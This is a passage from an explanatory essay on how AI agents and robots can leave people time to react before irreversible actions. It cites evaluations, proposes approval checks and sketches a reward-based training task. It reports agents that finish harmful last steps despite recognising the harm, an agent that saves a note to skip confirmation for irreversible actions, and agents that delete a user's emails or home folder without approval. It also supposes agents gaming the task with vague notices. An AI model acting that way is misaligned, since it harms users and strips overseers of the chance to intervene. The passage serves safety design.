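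Newer evaluations examine harmful last steps directly. *SEAM* (2026) gives agents ordinary tasks of at least 10 to 12 steps, spread over two applications and ending in an irreversible confirmation. One page contains a fact about a person who is not part of the conversation, and another contains a fact about an object. The two facts show only in combination that the final step would harm the person. For example, an agent might order a meal with nuts for a guest whose profile mentions a nut allergy. *SEAM* found that agents know of the harm and go ahead anyway. Training therefore needs to teach agents to stop as well as to recognise risks.

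An agent can also stop asking for confirmation. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user told an agent to delete a file from a development machine without asking first. The agent saved a note that this user preferred action over confirmation, "even for irreversible actions", which turned approval for one low-risk deletion into a general rule. A later task was to remove an unreliable step that applied a security policy. Without the note, the agent behaved safely in all ten runs. In one, it asked the user to confirm and explained that the removal could leave storage less restricted. Such notes should record which action the user approved and how long the approval lasts.

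An agent can lose an instruction to wait. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an agent called OpenClaw that deleted the emails of a safety director at Meta. She believed that it had lost her instruction to wait for approval when it summarised a long conversation. A check outside the model would not have depended on the agent's memory.

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) proposes such a check for agents that type commands. It sorts commands into those that only read data, those whose effects people can reverse, and destructive ones. A destructive command runs only if the agent's confidence is high enough and a person approves. Even approval of the exact command may not be enough. In another incident described in the insurance paper, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol filled in a folder name incorrectly and deleted the user's home folder. A reviewer who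 saw only the command might have approved it, but a list of the files it would delete could have revealed the mistake in seconds.

Agents can catch some of their mistakes before anyone has to respond to them. Oh and Ok (2026), in *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, had an agent predict the effect of each action that would change something, list specific ways the action could be wrong, and test them without changing anything. The agent acted only if the tests ruled out every suspected problem. On difficult tasks in simulated apps, this raised the success rate by 14.9 percentage points over the best alternative when the model reasoned at length first, and by 25.2 points when it didn't. The method reduces the number of mistakes people have to respond to, though it doesn't give them more time to respond.

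### A sketch of a training task

The following task is a sketch with illustrative numbers, not a published experiment. An agent has to delete old folders in a simulated company. A simulated reviewer knows which folders people still need, but takes 20 minutes to read a notice and cancel a deletion. The agent earns 10 points per folder and loses 0.1 points for each minute of delay. It also loses 4 points for asking the reviewer a question that she must answer, and 1 point for making a backup. The target margin is 10 minutes, and the agent loses 0.5 points for each minute it falls short.

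If the agent sends a notice and deletes the folder at once, the margin is minus 20 minutes. The shortfall is 30 minutes, so the agent loses 15 points and ends up with minus 5. The last column below gives the average score if the reviewer is away one time in ten and needs 200 minutes when away.

| What the agent does | Reviewer always needs 20 minutes | Reviewer is sometimes away |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a notice and deletes at once | −5 | −14 |
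| Sends a notice and deletes after 30 minutes | 7 | −2 |
| Asks for approval and waits | 4 | 2.2 |
| Sends a notice, deletes at once and keeps a backup for a day | 9 | 9 |

The agent should learn to make a backup whenever it can. If it can't, it should learn to give notice when the reviewer always responds within 20 minutes, and to wait for approval when she may be away. An agent trained only with the punctual reviewer would never learn when to wait for approval. The penalty applies whether or not somebody needed the folder, so the agent learns to leave time even when nothing would have gone wrong.

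The agent might exploit the task by sending vague notices or fifty at once. To discourage this, a language model could play the simulated reviewer. It would have to work out which folders each notice concerns, handle one notice at a time, and take longer over unclear ones. The final test should use slower reviewers than training did, and different tools, and should compare the agent with one that always asks.

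### Systems that freeze

A system that must leave everyone enough time may never move. Suppose each person near a delivery robot has an independent 5 per cent chance of needing more time to react than the robot's next movement allows. With 20 people nearby, the chance that all of them have enough time is about 36 per cent. With 100 people, it is less than 1 per cent.

Even two cautious cars can block each other. Naumann and colleagues simulated a road that narrows to one lane, with a car approaching from each side. When each car predicted that the other would keep its speed, both stopped and neither went through. When the cars used a cooperative planner, which took into account what would suit both cars, one went first.

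The planner also has a safeguard in case the other driver does not behave as expected. It starts with a 50 per cent chance that the driver is behaving as expected, and halves the chance that they are not after each second of consistent behaviour. Once backing out would soon require braking harder than 3 m/s², the planner continues only if the chance of expected behaviour is above 95 per cent. Four seconds of consistent behaviour are enough, because they raise it to about 97 per cent. In simulation, the automated car yielded early when the other driver ignored it.

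The test involved only two vehicles, so it doesn't show that the method would work in a crowd. A robot in a crowd can slow down instead of stopping. At 0.5 m/s, it gives someone 2 m away four seconds to step aside, compared with one second at 2 m/s. The penalty should count only delays the robot causes, because people in a crowd also delay each other.

### People who exploit a yielding machine

Adam Millard-Ball, who studies urban transport, has used game theory to argue that pedestrians could step out in front of automated cars with little fear, because they would know the cars will stop. They hesitate with human drivers, who may not be paying attention. If enough people do this, automated cars will travel very slowly in cities, and their owners will want cars that yield less readily.

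One reply is that leaving others time to react does not give them priority. A car with right of way can keep going at a moderate speed, in plain view, as long as people have time to stay out of its path. Traffic law can also penalise pedestrians who deliberately obstruct cars. But the car still has to stop for someone who steps out, so a person willing to risk a fine can always make it wait. Any car that reliably avoids hitting people has this weakness, whether or not it leaves others time to react.

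Training can prepare a system for people who try to exploit its willingness to give way. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the bystander followed a fixed policy, so it could not learn to exploit the assistant. Developers could add simulated people who test how far the system will give way. An AI agent faces a similar problem if anyone can delay its work by objecting repeatedly. Its operator could allow each affected person one extension and send further objections to someone with the authority to decide.

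### Needless requests and pressure to be first

Agents that ask too often waste people's time and cause approval fatigue. Ellis and colleagues avoided clarifying questions for a related reason, that they interrupt the user's work. A simple rule is to ask only when:

chance of a mistake × time lost if it happens > time the question takes

If a question takes one minute and a wrong deletion would take ten hours to repair, the agent should ask when the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 600. If a backup allows recovery in five minutes, it should ask only when the chance is above 1 in 5. This rule assumes the person would notice the mistake when asked, and every needless question makes that less likely. The agent must also estimate the chance reliably, because an agent that is confidently wrong will not ask. For permanent deletions, a fixed requirement for approval is therefore safer than the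 agent's own judgement.

Competition is harder to deal with, because the company that waits bears the disadvantage while other people get most of the benefit. Yang and colleagues found that protecting bystanders made the assistant less useful to its own user, and customers may choose a product without that protection. Some safeguards take very little effort, such as returning a key, keeping a backup or sending a notice earlier. Companies have a good reason to provide these anyway, since their own customers sometimes need to undo a mistake.

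Larger margins probably require a minimum that applies to every competitor, as the lane-change rules apply to every car maker. Regulators would have to test the finished system, because a company could train with a generous target but give that target too little weight to affect the system's behavior.
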